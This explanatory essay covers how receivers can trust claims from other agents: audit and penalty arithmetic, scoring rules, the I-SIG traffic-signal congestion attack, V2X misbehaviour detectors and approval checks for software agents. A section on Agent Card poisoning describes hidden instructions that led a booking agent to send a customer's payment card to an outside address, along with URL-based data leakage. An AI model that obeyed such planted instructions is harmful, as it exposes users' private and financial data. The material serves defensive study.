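An audit checks a claim after the event, for example by comparing an ambulance's request for a green light with the dispatcher's log. Let *G* be the gain from a lie, *p* the chance that the controller audits it, and *F* the penalty. The expected penalty is *pF*, so lying doesn't pay if

*pF* > *G*, or *F* > *G*/*p*.

If a lie saves 3 minutes and the controller audits 5% of claims, the penalty has to be worth more than 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 minutes to the sender. If it audits only 1%, the penalty has to exceed five hours.

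If the audit happens before the light changes, the penalty can be slightly smaller, at 57 minutes, because a liar who fails it also loses the 3 minutes. Timing matters much more in other settings. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) points out that a planner that audits first can withhold the resource, but by the time of a later audit the agent has already used it.

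They study a planner in the second position that also doesn't know how often each agent has urgent needs. It cannot charge fines, so it can punish an agent only through later rounds. To do this fairly, it estimates how often each agent would win if everyone were honest, and lets agents flag estimates that look biased. The bound on the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it roughly doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. The total loss from giving the resource to the wrong agent stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are.

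The controller also has to be able to collect the penalty. One way is to take a deposit and return it unless an audit finds the sender's claim false. The deposit has to cover the whole penalty, so a driver must put up money or credits worth more than an hour of time to save three minutes. A haulage company could probably afford that. The father on his way to hospital might not have the money, and the controller would then reject his true claim.

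### When the audit is wrong

Suppose an audit detects 90% of the lies it examines but also wrongly condemns 5% of true claims. Honest senders now face some risk of a penalty, so only the extra risk from lying deters anyone. The penalty has to exceed

3 ÷ (0.05 × (0.90 − 0.05)) ≈ 71 minutes.

An honest claim leads to a penalty with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or once in 400 claims. An ambulance service that made 4,000 honest requests a year would receive about ten penalties of 71 minutes each.

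If lies are rare, most penalties fall on honest senders. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are false. If the controller audits 500 of the claims, it catches four or five liars and punishes about 25 senders who told the truth.

Honest senders lose an average of about 11 seconds per claim, and only more accurate audits reduce that loss. More frequent audits let the controller impose smaller penalties, but honest senders receive them more often, so their average loss stays the same. Dai and colleagues show that their method still works when audits contain random errors or when agents can distort the results.

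### Scoring forecasts

Some claims are forecasts, such as a 30% chance that a job will run past midnight. A single outcome can't show whether the agent reported its true estimate, but a proper scoring rule can still give honest reports the best score on average.

The Brier score is a common example. The penalty is the square of the difference between the reported probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent believes that the true probability is *r*, it expects a penalty of

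*r*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *r*)*q*² = (*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The agent can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* = *r*. If *r* is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.57 for a report of 0.9. Squaring the difference matters because if the penalty were the plain difference, an agent that believed 0.3 would do best by reporting 0.

A Brier score penalty makes honest forecasts the best choice only if the forecast has no other effect on the agent. Suppose a forecast of 1 gets a job done 6 minutes sooner than a forecast of 0, with forecasts in between in proportion, and the scheduler penalizes the agent by 60 minutes times its Brier score. Exaggerating by *x* saves the agent 6*x* minutes and adds 60*x*² minutes to its expected penalty, so the agent does best by exaggerating by 0.05. A heavier penalty would reduce the exaggeration but not eliminate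 it.

The scheduler also has to observe the outcome. If an agent warns that its job will miss a deadline unless it runs first, and the scheduler runs it first, nobody learns whether the warning was accurate.

### Senders that want to do harm

The calculations so far assume that the sender wants to save time. A saboteur may think stopping traffic is worth a 60-minute penalty.

Payments offer some protection. In the cluster example, a saboteur that outbids all three departments with a useless one-hour job pays $110, which is what the delay costs them. However, it can also raise the departments' bills without paying anything. If it reports an hourly cost of $9 and waits at the back of the queue, the scheduler charges every department an extra $9 for delaying it.

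Karma and quotas limit how many times a saboteur can jump ahead of others, but not the damage it does each time. It can save its credits or marks until it meets a car carrying a patient. Audits may identify the saboteur, but only after the damage is done, and a scoring rule doesn't deter a sender whose goals don't depend on its score.

Lin and colleagues designed their mechanism for the shared cluster with hostile agents in mind. Each lab reports how many high-value jobs it has waiting. If there are ten labs, "high-value" means the top tenth of that lab's own usual jobs. The scheduler picks at random among the labs that report at least one. It also tracks harm directly by keeping a running estimate, for every pair of labs, of how much one lab's reports have reduced the service the other could expect. When that estimate passes a limit, the first lab has to report zero for a while. An honest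 lab rarely reaches the limit because its reports help and hurt the others about equally over time.

Each lab's benchmark is the value of its best jobs that fit in an equal share of the cluster's time. Over a long period, an honest lab can get at least about 63% of this value, even if all the other labs conspire against it. The figure approaches 100% when jobs can wait a long time without losing their value.

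### Senders that can open new accounts

That guarantee assumes a fixed set of labs. A saboteur that could register ten more would get a new allowance of harm with each one.

Quotas have the same weakness, because ten accounts with two marks each have 20 marks in total, enough to mark every job in the earlier example as urgent. Karma systems that give each new account some starting credits, or an equal share of the common pot, also reward people for opening more accounts. Similarly, the *CARMA* paper by Elokda and colleagues notes that when China rationed road use by licence plate, wealthy travellers bought additional vehicles. Starting every account at zero would remove part of the reward, but a genuine newcomer with an emergency would then have nothing to bid.

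Payments are harder to evade with multiple accounts, because the scheduler charges for each request separately. A department that splits its jobs between two accounts gets no discount, and may pay more because one account has to pay for delaying the other. But the scheduler must collect payment before it runs the job, or the sender can abandon the account without paying.

Penalties after an audit, like bad forecasting scores, lose most of their effect when senders can easily replace their identities. If a sender can open a new account with ten minutes' effort, it loses only ten minutes by escaping a 60-minute penalty. At an audit rate of 5%, its expected loss is half a minute, far below the 3-minute gain from lying. To make lying unprofitable, the controller would have to audit more than 30% of claims or hold a deposit worth more than 60 minutes, which the sender would lose whatever name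 it used next.

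## Fourth view: limit what any single claim can set in motion

Penalties do little against a saboteur or a sender that can replace its identity in ten minutes. Some engineers therefore assume that a few false claims will get past every check, and they design the receiver so that acting on one does little damage.

The best argument for this approach is that it works whatever the cause of the false claim. If a junction never adds more than ten seconds of green light on request, that limit applies to a liar, a broken sensor and a hijacked agent. The junction needs no history of the sender, no witnesses and no estimate of what the sender gains. Hu and Rong, who call this mechanism "constraint", describe it as a substitute for trust and the last line of defence when the other mechanisms fail.

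### One car against a junction

In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) showed what can happen when one claim has too much influence. They studied I-SIG, a traffic-signal system sponsored by the U.S. Department of Transportation. I-SIG reads the position and speed that each connected car broadcasts, estimates when the car will reach the stop line, and sets the green lights to minimise total delay. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, it had cut total delay by 26.6%.

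The attacker in the study has one car with a valid certificate and falsifies only the position and speed it reports. The car can be parked at a petrol station beside the junction. Chen and colleagues took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic and tried every possible false report on each. With I-SIG's default settings, the most damaging report raised total delay by 68.1% on average.

The attack more than cancelled the system's benefit. If total delay without I-SIG is 100, the system reduces it to 73.4, and the attack raises it to 73.4 × 1.681 = 123.4, which is 23.4% more than if the city had never installed the system. An attacker with an ordinary laptop could do almost as much damage by trying about four well-chosen reports before each decision.

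### The last vehicle advantage

One extra report mattered, even though a junction usually has over 100 vehicles near it, because I-SIG planned only a short way ahead. The system divides its plan into stages, which alternate between the two crossing roads. By default it planned only two stages, so each stream of traffic appeared once. It also gave priority to plans that left the fewest vehicles unserved, and among those it chose the one with the least delay.

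Suppose the main road's real queue will clear in 15 seconds, and the attacker reports a nonexistent car that will arrive on that road in 40 seconds. The plan contains no later green light for the main road, so the software keeps the current one on for the late car. If 20 cars are waiting on the side road, each waits an extra 25 seconds. Chen and colleagues call this the last vehicle advantage, because whichever car arrives last can determine the plan.

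With four or more stages, each stream gets a second turn, and the software can make the late car wait until then. Planning five stages cut the effect of the attack from 68.1% to 11.5% when every car was connected. The developers had chosen two because the roadside computer was slow. A plan has to be ready within the minimum green time, typically five to seven seconds, and even three stages took more than three seconds to compute. Without an attacker, planning two stages caused only 6.5% more delay than planning five, so it looked like a sensible compromise.

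Adding stages did not solve a related problem. When fewer than 95% of cars are connected, I-SIG has to estimate where the others are. It finds the stopped connected car farthest from the stop line and assumes a queue fills the lane up to that point, with one vehicle every 6.56 metres. An attacker who reports a stopped car 260 metres back in an empty lane therefore adds about 40 imaginary vehicles.

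Chen and colleagues tested this attack in hour-long simulations of a real junction, using traffic they had counted there. With five-stage planning, total delay rose by 133% to 193%, depending on the share of connected cars. The longer plan let the controller postpone the same real cars repeatedly, so the delays built up. Left-turning cars overflowed their lane and blocked the traffic going straight. During the jam on one approach, 22% of vehicles took over seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

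### The limits that held

The attacker could not control the lights directly. The signal hardware enforced a minimum and a maximum length for every green light, whatever the planning software requested. A yellow light and a short all-clear period still separated conflicting streams of traffic. The attack caused jams, but it could not give two conflicting streams a green light at once.

These limits did not prevent the jams because they applied to each green light separately. An attacker could send a false report that pushed one green light to its maximum, then send another at the next planning decision. The minimum guaranteed the blocked left-turn lane some green time in every round, but too little to clear the queue. The controller had no limit on how much delay one vehicle's reports could cause over an hour.

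### What researchers have found since

The 2018 results come from simulation. Chen and colleagues explain on their project page, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, that they could not test with hundreds of real cars because of cost and ethics. They also assumed that the attacker knew the junction's layout and control software.

In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption about the software. Their attacker cannot see the control logic, so it learns an approximation and uses that to choose false reports. *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examines attacks and countermeasures on a test platform that combines virtual traffic with a real V2X network.

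The most detailed defence, also tested in simulation, comes from Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*. Roadside cameras cover only about 90 metres, while the false cars usually appear some 300 metres away. The detector therefore starts with the cars in view and uses a standard model of how drivers follow one another to estimate where the cars behind them should be. It picks the five cars whose reports differ most from these estimates. It then recalculates the signal plan without each one in turn, and flags a car if removing it reduces total delay by more than a set amount.

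This caught at least 95% of attacks while raising false alarms in 7% of normal cases. It made no errors when every car was connected. With only a quarter connected, cutting false alarms to 1% reduced detection to about 70%.

Tampa, Florida, had planned to use I-SIG in a trial of connected vehicles. Installation delays and equipment problems forced the team to drop some applications, and *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation* (Balke and Simek, 2022) lists seven that were finally deployed, without I-SIG among them. So the published defences are still proposals, with promising test results but no proven record in busy traffic.

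### Rules for a bounded response

The I-SIG attack suggests that a hard limit should apply to the total effect of a sender's claims as well as to each response. Suppose a junction repeats its sequence of lights every 90 seconds, or 40 times an hour, and may add ten seconds of green on request. A sender that lies in every cycle takes 400 seconds an hour from the other road. If the junction grants at most one extension every five minutes, the sender can take only 120 seconds an hour.

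No single sender should be able to decide the outcome. Suppose five connected cars in a queue each provide enough data for a separate estimate of its length, and the estimates are 40, 42, 45, 47 and 290 metres. A controller that uses the largest estimate lets the fifth car alone determine the result. A controller that uses the median gets 45 metres, and would still get 45 if the fifth estimate were 2,900 metres. This protection requires five different senders, so one radio unit with several pseudonym certificates could still defeat it.

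A controller could also use Shen and colleagues' recalculation test as a limit and ignore any report that changes the plan too much. In their simulations, many false alarms involved an honest car stopped in an empty lane, waiting to squeeze into the next one. I-SIG treated the car as the end of a long queue. Accusing the driver of lying would be unfair, but ignoring the report would still improve the signal plan.

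Claims should also expire, as the ambulance's warning described earlier does after two seconds. I-SIG accepted cars that were up to 130 seconds from the stop line, which gave a false report plenty of time to influence the plan. A stricter controller could hold a green light for a late car only briefly, and stop counting the car if the detector buried at the stop line doesn't register it on time. Chen and colleagues point out that many junctions already have these detectors.

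Finally, an agent can require less evidence to become more cautious than to take more risk. A car might slow down slightly for an unconfirmed report of a pedestrian, because a false report would delay it by only a few seconds. It should not speed up on a stranger's report that the road is clear, since somebody could die if that report is false.

### When caution causes the harm

The rule about caution is harder to apply when the cautious response is to brake. A car that stops suddenly for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind, and drivers would soon switch off a system that often braked needlessly.

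The Tampa trial suggests how often this could happen even without attackers. More than 1,000 volunteers drove cars that could show warnings on the rear-view mirror. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Before-and-After Study of Connected Vehicle Applications Reveals Mobility Benefits* (2021), only 9 of 150 forward-collision warnings in the morning-queue part of the trial were correct, as were about 8 of 61 warnings about cars turning in front of a streetcar. Elsewhere in the trial, 26 of 64 collision and emergency-braking warnings were correct. The cars had no cameras to show what had happened, so the evaluators inferred these figures from driving data.

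The system only alerted drivers, and the figures do not show how many of them braked. But if automated cars had made an emergency stop for each of those 150 warnings, 141 of the stops would have been unnecessary.

A graded response avoids most of this harm. Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) receives an unconfirmed warning and eases off for two seconds, decelerating at 1 m/s² to 23 metres per second. With full braking at 8 m/s², it can then stop in 33 metres instead of 39, and the driver behind barely has to react. The car can wait to brake hard until its own sensors, or an independent witness, confirm the danger.

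A cautious response can also be what a liar wants. Drivers who pull over for a false ambulance clear the road for the impostor, and so do drivers who take another route because of an invented traffic jam. Designers therefore have to ask who benefits from a cautious response before they make it easy to trigger.

### Delivering, authorising and executing

Software agents can't ease off the accelerator, but their designers can limit what a message does by separating three powers that a single agent often holds. Zhu and colleagues describe each as a separate structure:

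- The communication structure specifies which agents can deliver messages to which others.
- The authorisation structure specifies, for each protected action, which groups of signers can approve it.
- The execution structure specifies which agents can ask a tool to act, and whether the tool checks for a valid approval first.

One agent might pass on a message that a $100 expense claim is approved when nobody has approved it, and another agent might then ask the payment tool to pay it. If the tool itself checks the approval, even a persuasive message can't make it pay.

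The tool's check is ordinary code that doesn't interpret the message. It confirms that enough of the right people signed, that they signed this action for this expense claim, and that the approval is recent. Two signatures from the same person count as one. The limit fails if an agent can reach the money without going through the check, for example by using a general-purpose program to access the bank account.

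### How many signers a liar needs

Zhu and colleagues measure the strength of an approval rule by its authority cut, the smallest number of signers an attacker has to compromise to get a false claim through the check. If *Q* stands for any group of signers whose joint approval is enough, then

authority cut = the smallest possible size of *Q*.

If one manager can approve the $100 expense, the cut is one, because an attacker who controls that manager's key can produce a valid approval. If any two of three managers must sign, the cut is two. Passing the claim through ten more agents doesn't change the cut, since none of them can sign.

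To see what the second signature is worth, suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each manager, independently of the others. With one named approver, a false claim can pass 1% of the time. Under the two-of-three rule, the attacker needs at least two keys, which happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 times in 10,000. The larger group also helps when people are away. If each manager is available 90% of the time, at least two of the three are available 97% of the time.

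Both calculations assume the managers are independent. If two of them keep their keys on the same server, an attacker who breaks into it gets both keys, and the two-of-three rule is no better than a single signature. The cut also assumes that honest managers don't sign false claims. If two of them approve whatever their assistants put in front of them, an attacker can get a false claim signed without stealing any keys.

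The authority cut measures how hard it is to obtain a false approval, but not how much that approval can then do, so the payment tool still needs its own limits on amounts. A company might allow automatic payments of up to $20 without a signed approval, with a total of $100 a day, and require two signatures for anything larger. An attacker who hasn't compromised a signer could then take at most $100 a day, however many convincing messages it sends.

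Hu and Rong propose a similar scale with four levels. Agents can read public information with few checks, and can make small reversible payments if they sign for them. Larger actions require strong proof and permissions that expire quickly. Life-critical actions also require human approval and limits that nobody can override. If an agent tries something above its current level, the platform blocks the action until the agent passes the stricter checks.

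### A claim is data, not an instruction

These limits protect the tool, but the language model that chooses which tools to use is still vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads its owner's instructions and other agents' claims as text in the same input.

Agent Card poisoning exploits this. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a demonstration in which a customer asked an agent to book a hotel. The agent had already collected descriptions of other agents, and it gave them to its language model along with the booking request and a list of tools. One description contained hidden instructions. The model followed them and sent the customer's name, travel details and payment card to an outside address, then went ahead with the booking as usual. Each step used a tool the agent was allowed to use.

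A signature on the card would not have helped, because an attacker can sign its own card. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for published cards on 36.1 million domains and found 310. Two reviewers judged 27 of them suspicious and one malicious. One card, for example, included the claim that its agent should be the "top recommendation" for cryptocurrency tools. Poisoned cards therefore seem rare so far, although the reviewers judged only the text and not how the agents behaved.

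Filters can catch many poisoned cards, but not all. In tests on the same 310 cards, the most accurate language model flagged 25 of the 28 bad ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Another model caught all 28 but also flagged 46% of the harmless cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues limit the damage from a mistake by running the filter as a separate model with no tools and no memory. If a card takes control of that model, the worst outcome is a wrong verdict.

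The booking agent could have had similar limits. It had tools to fetch pages from any web address, send data to any address, and run arbitrary code, but it needed none of them to pass a booking to another agent. Even a tool that only fetches pages can leak a card number, because the model can write the number into the address it requests. If all three tools had been removed, the agent would have had no direct way to follow the planted instructions and send the card details to the outside address. Removing them would not protect a customer whose agent chose the attacker's own booking service, because that service would receive the details as part of the booking. A payment credential that works for only one purchase would reduce the loss in that case.

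### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish data from instructions in the guidance for their models. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI gave quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default. The model should treat any instructions in them as information. This applies to another agent's message when it arrives as tool output, unless someone with authority has told the model to follow it.

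Anthropic takes a similar position in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Claude should treat instructions from parties it isn't working for as information, and should be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. If an agent that cannot approve an action relays an approval, as in the refund example, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved, and check it against other information if the consequences could be serious.

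This guidance shapes what a model tries to do but can't guarantee that the model will follow it. A payment tool that checks approvals itself will refuse an unauthorised payment even if the model mistakenly requests one.

### What tight limits cost

An ambulance 300 metres from a junction, travelling at 50 km/h, needs about 22 seconds to reach it. If the junction can extend a green light by at most ten seconds, and the light was about to change, the ambulance arrives about 12 seconds too late. Raising the limit to 25 seconds gets the ambulance through, but it also lets each false request delay cross traffic by up to 25 seconds.

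Limits on repeated requests have the same problem. A rule of one extension every five minutes keeps a liar from getting repeated extensions, but it also denies one to a second ambulance on its way to the same crash. Taking the median filters out a false report of a long queue, but it would also filter out a true report from the first car to reach the end of the queue.

For software agents, the drawback is that work doesn't get done. Hu and Rong warn that agents with too many restrictions perform poorly. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on only 0.8% of true claims when the rules required two of three signatures. That was one model in an artificial test, but a real company could have the same difficulty if an urgent payment needed approval from two managers at three in the morning.

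Engineers can reduce these drawbacks by giving better-supported claims looser limits. A junction might allow 25 seconds for a vehicle with an ambulance's certificate, ten for a late bus and none for a private car. The father with an injured child then gets nothing, and an attacker who takes over an ambulance's radio unit gets the full 25 seconds. The designers therefore still have to choose a maximum they could tolerate an attacker using.

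## Can checks catch false claims without delaying real emergencies?

A junction could safely give ambulances a long green light if it could reliably tell them from impostors. Two rates measure how well a detector does this. The detection rate is the share of false messages that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true messages that it flags. Making a detector stricter usually raises both. False alarms matter especially for emergency claims because each one could delay a real ambulance.

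### The data behind the numbers

Researchers often test V2X detectors on VeReMi, a family of simulated message logs that record which messages are false. In *VeReMi* (2018), van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl released the first version because detectors were hard to compare without a shared dataset. According to VeReMi's *Datasets*, that version contained five attacks, which mainly falsified a car's position. A 2020 extension added sensor errors and more attacks, such as false speeds and replayed messages.

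The latest version, *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026), simulates city streets and motorways around Ingolstadt, Germany, at 2 a.m. and 7 a.m. Its drivers are normal, cautious or aggressive, and 20% of the vehicles are attackers. The 15 attacks include feigned braking and a Sybil attack that imitates congestion. The dataset uses one part of the area for training detectors and another for testing them, so they can't score well by memorising particular streets. *VeReMi NextGen* reports that these attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 extension. The published results for the detectors described below all come from other data.

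### The best results

*Physics Joins AI* (Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2025) combines physical rules with a neural network. The rules predict a car's speed and position from its previous message and flag large departures from the prediction. The network checks for irregular patterns across five messages. The rules and the network each produce a verdict and a confidence level, and if the verdicts differ, the system uses the one with the higher confidence.

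*AttentionGuard* (Li, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) studied platoons, groups of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. The last row of the table gives the results for the paper's general model, calculated from its published counts of correct and incorrect decisions.

| Detector | False data caught | True data flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ghiro and colleagues, rules only | 86.4% | 9.5% |
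| Ghiro and colleagues, network only | 93.7% to 100%, depending on the attack | 1.0% |
| Ghiro and colleagues, combined | 93.8% to 100%, depending on the attack | Under 0.05% |
| Li and colleagues, general model | 92.8% | 13.0% |

Combining the two methods removed nearly all the false alarms. Replaying another car's messages was the hardest attack to catch, because a message repeated after a short delay is still almost true. Some errors came from the simulation, in which cars sent only one message a second and could turn 90 degrees in a tenth of a second, making honest cars' movements look impossible.

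Li and colleagues report an F1 score of up to 0.95 for the platoon detector, but that figure alone can mislead. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The 0.95 comes from a model trained for one position in the platoon, and it averages the results for attacks and honest driving. About a third of the general model's flags were false alarms.

Receivers can also pool their judgements. *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which cars compare each other's reports with their own sensor data and send votes to a central authority. If a car's reputation falls too low, other cars stop acting on its data until its reputation recovers. In simulations of two cities, this let through about 230 times fewer bad messages than other approaches, but it blocked about 4.2 times as many good ones. That may be acceptable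 for shared sensor data, because another car can often supply the same view, but no one else can make an ambulance's request for a green light.

### Unfamiliar roads and attacks

Ghiro and colleagues also tested their detector in a simulated motorway platoon of four vehicles travelling at about 100 km/h, although they had trained its network only on city traffic in Luxembourg. When a vehicle detected a false message, the platoon widened its gaps from about 15 metres to 35 and stopped relying on the radio. For three attacks, this cut the share of simulations that ended in a collision from 100% to zero. The detector missed some replayed messages, and some of those runs still ended in collisions.

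This is encouraging evidence about new roads, but the attacks were the same types as in training. In *VEHIGAN*, Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues came closer to testing on unfamiliar attacks. They trained their networks only on honest traffic in a simulated Boston, although they used some example attacks to choose the best networks. They then tested the detector on 35 attacks.

They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random false sample as more suspicious than a random true one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Their detector averaged 0.89, and a simpler network with the same inputs averaged 0.93. But all seven detectors they compared scored between 0.48 and 0.53 when a car shifted its reported position by a constant amount. A car that always reports a position ten metres to the left of its true one still appears to move normally, so its messages are physically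 consistent.

A detector that learns from examples of this attack can do much better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.98 for constant shifts in VeReMi. The two results come from different simulations and use different measures, so they aren't directly comparable. The trained detector may have done better because it learned where the roads in its data run, which wouldn't help it in another city.

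Sedar and Kalalas also removed some of the data to imitate the gaps that buildings and lost radio messages cause. With 20% of values missing at random, the F1 score for detecting a car that keeps reporting one fixed position fell from 0.98 to 0.58. An attacker could also fill the gaps with values that resemble honest traffic, which worked in 58% to 78% of attempts against a detector that had made no errors on complete data. The detector's overall accuracy stayed around 90% during these attacks because it still classified most of the honest traffic correctly. A model built from decision trees resisted this attack much better but generally coped worse with ordinary gaps.

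Some attackers may want a detector to reject true messages. For example, an attacker who could interfere slightly with an ambulance's sensors might get its genuine warnings rejected. Shahriar and colleagues found that well-chosen changes of about 1% to honest data made their individual networks flag about half of it. Using several networks together usually kept that figure below 5%.

### What false messages do to traffic

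Detection rates count all false messages equally, but one may do more harm than a thousand others. In most VeReMi tests, cars can't react to the messages they receive, so the logs don't show which false messages would cause collisions. In November 2026, Gaber and colleagues published a closed-loop simulation in which some cars react to messages and their movements affect the traffic around them.

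Gaber and colleagues tested 76 attack profiles, sorted into nine groups, in an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. Of the vehicles, 374 (20%) were attackers, and another 150 adjusted their speed in response to messages. The researchers repeated the hour with no attack, with each group separately, and with all nine together.

| Attack | Collisions | Collisions while a car was acting on false data |
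|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
| False speed and related motion data | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| Flooding the radio channel | 65 | 0 |
| Attacks aimed at safety applications | 60 | 1 |
| All nine groups together | 66 | 7 |

False speeds did the most damage, raising collisions by 59%. In one case, a stationary car reported travelling at 46 metres per second (166 km/h). The car behind accelerated and hit it two seconds later. Flooding produced about twice as many messages from attackers as false speeds did, but did not increase collisions.

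The combined attack left the number of collisions unchanged, but near-collisions rose from 794 to 859. A near-collision is an encounter in which two vehicles would have hit each other within 1.5 seconds if they had kept moving as they were. A safety test that counted only collisions would have missed the increase.

The results give little evidence of how much harm detectors would prevent, because none was running. A simple check might have prevented the crash with the stationary car, whose reported position should have changed by 46 metres every second. The study also used one traffic scenario with fixed random choices, so differences of a few collisions may be due to chance. The 66 collisions without any attack suggest how artificial the traffic was. The simulator's usual safe-speed check was off whenever a reacting car followed a command based on messages.

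### Almost no tests of false ambulances

None of the 15 attacks in VeReMi NextGen is a false claim to be an ambulance or a false report of a child in the road. The paper lists pedestrians and other vulnerable road users only as a possible future addition. The other detectors above were tested on false positions, speeds, headings and similar data. The closed-loop study did include false emergency-braking warnings, but cars followed only five speed commands caused by them in one run and two in another, which is too few to show how dangerous such warnings are.

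The missing tests also matter for false alarms. A real ambulance may cross a red light, drive on the wrong side of the road or pass a queue at high speed. A detector trained on ordinary drivers, even aggressive ones, might flag this as impossible or suspicious. None of these studies measured the false-alarm rate for ambulances, which could be much higher than the rate for the traffic in these datasets.

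All the detection rates above come from simulations. Shahriar and colleagues say that real attack data is scarce for lack of deployed systems. Real trials have mostly revealed unintentional errors, such as the many mistaken collision warnings in Tampa.

### 712 lies between software agents

Software agents are easier to test because researchers can run the same tools that agents use at work. Ghosh built a benchmark called PCM-Lies to test Proof-Carrying Messages, the protocol described earlier that attaches independent records to claims. Of the benchmark's 926 messages, 712 are lies. To make the lies, Ghosh ran real software tests, fetched pages from a local web server, wrote files and recorded approvals, then created messages that misreported the results.

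The lies fall into 16 classes. In some, the sender invents an event or misstates its outcome. In others, the sender attaches forged or borrowed evidence, claims an approval covers more than it does, replays old messages, or writes a web address so that two programs read it differently.

PCM rejected 626 lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. All 10 relied on stale evidence, five about tests and five about files that an agent had since overwritten.

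Ghosh compared this with plain A2A and with models of six deployed protocols:

| What the receiver uses | Lies accepted, out of 712 | Honest messages fully accepted, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 | 83 |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | 712 | 83 |
| uAgents, with signed messages | 702 | 83 |
| Signed web requests with replay checks | 682 | 83 |
| SCITT, with receipts from a shared log | 550 | 83 |
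| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | 509 | 67 |
| AP2 payment mandates | 504 | 67 |
| PCM | 10 | 69 |

Signatures on cards and messages caught few lies because the liar was the legitimate sender. AP2 caught most lies about authority, but none of the 450 about tests, web addresses or files, which its mandates don't cover. A receiver that combined AP2, SCITT and signed web requests would still have accepted 365 lies.

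PCM was stricter with honest senders. Of their 83 messages, it marked 12 as unproven and rejected two. The two rejected messages truthfully reported contacting a website, but the site had returned a "page not found" error, which PCM recorded as a failure. PCM also rejected 18 of 35 further messages that were true but unusually written, for example with an amount given as 12000.0 instead of 12000. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, PCM marked all of them unproven and rejected none.

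### Why the 1.4% figure needs care

PCM accepted 10 of 712 lies (1.4%), but Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies. The first version of the benchmark exposed flaws that let PCM accept 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh fixed several of them, added 47 messages to test the fixes, and ran the benchmark again. This is a good way to improve a protocol, but it means the final score partly measures PCM's performance on lies Ghosh had already used to improve it. Even then, PCM missed two targets set in advance, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims, of which it proved 97.4%.

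The comparison is also limited because Ghosh modelled the other protocols from their specifications instead of running their software, and designed these models after seeing PCM's results. Most of those protocols were never meant to prove that a test had passed. AP2's score is also uncertain, since its model rejected some lies only because of missing data that a real message might contain. Ghosh estimates that a faithful model would accept about 553 lies.

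All the runs used one machine and a signer assumed to be honest. The benchmark doesn't cover claims about urgency or a customer's age, or truthful reports of tests that check nothing useful.

### Most flagged emergencies may be real

When lies are rare, most flags fall on honest senders, which is also a problem with imperfect audits. Suppose junctions in a region receive 10,000 emergency claims a year and 2% are false. A detector flags 95% of the false claims and 3% of the true ones. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for ambulances.

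| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 484 flagged claims, 294 (61%) are real emergencies. True claims are so much more common than false ones that the 3% flagged by mistake outnumber the 95% of false claims that are caught.

The result depends heavily on the share of false claims, or base rate. With the same detector, the chance that a flagged claim is true would be:

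| Share of claims that are false | Chance that a flagged claim is true |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 61% |
| 0.2% | 94% |

In the VeReMi data that Ghiro and colleagues used, 30% of vehicles misbehave, and in VeReMi NextGen 20% do. These high shares give researchers enough attacks to study, but they make a flag look much more reliable than it would be if few ambulance claims in real traffic were false.

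An assumed false-alarm rate of 3% may also seem high beside the figure of under 0.05% for the best detector. But that figure is for single messages, and an ambulance sends four a second. If it sends 80 messages on its way to a junction and each has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9995⁸⁰ ≈ 4%.

This assumes the errors are independent. In practice they would probably cluster, which would lower the figure. A junction could also require several flags before it distrusts a claim, but it would then be slower to catch a liar.

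### When to yield to a suspicious claim

The junction should compare the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is true, *D* the cost of delaying a real ambulance, and *W* the cost of yielding needlessly. If the junction yields, its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it refuses, its expected cost is *pD*. Yielding is better when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If delaying an ambulance is 20 times worse than yielding needlessly, the junction should yield whenever *p*, the probability that the claim is true, exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. A flagged claim in the example has a 61% chance of being true, far above the threshold. If one needless yield counts as one unit of harm, refusing all 484 flagged claims would delay 294 ambulances and cause 294 × 20 = 5,880 units of harm, compared with 190 units from yielding to all of them.

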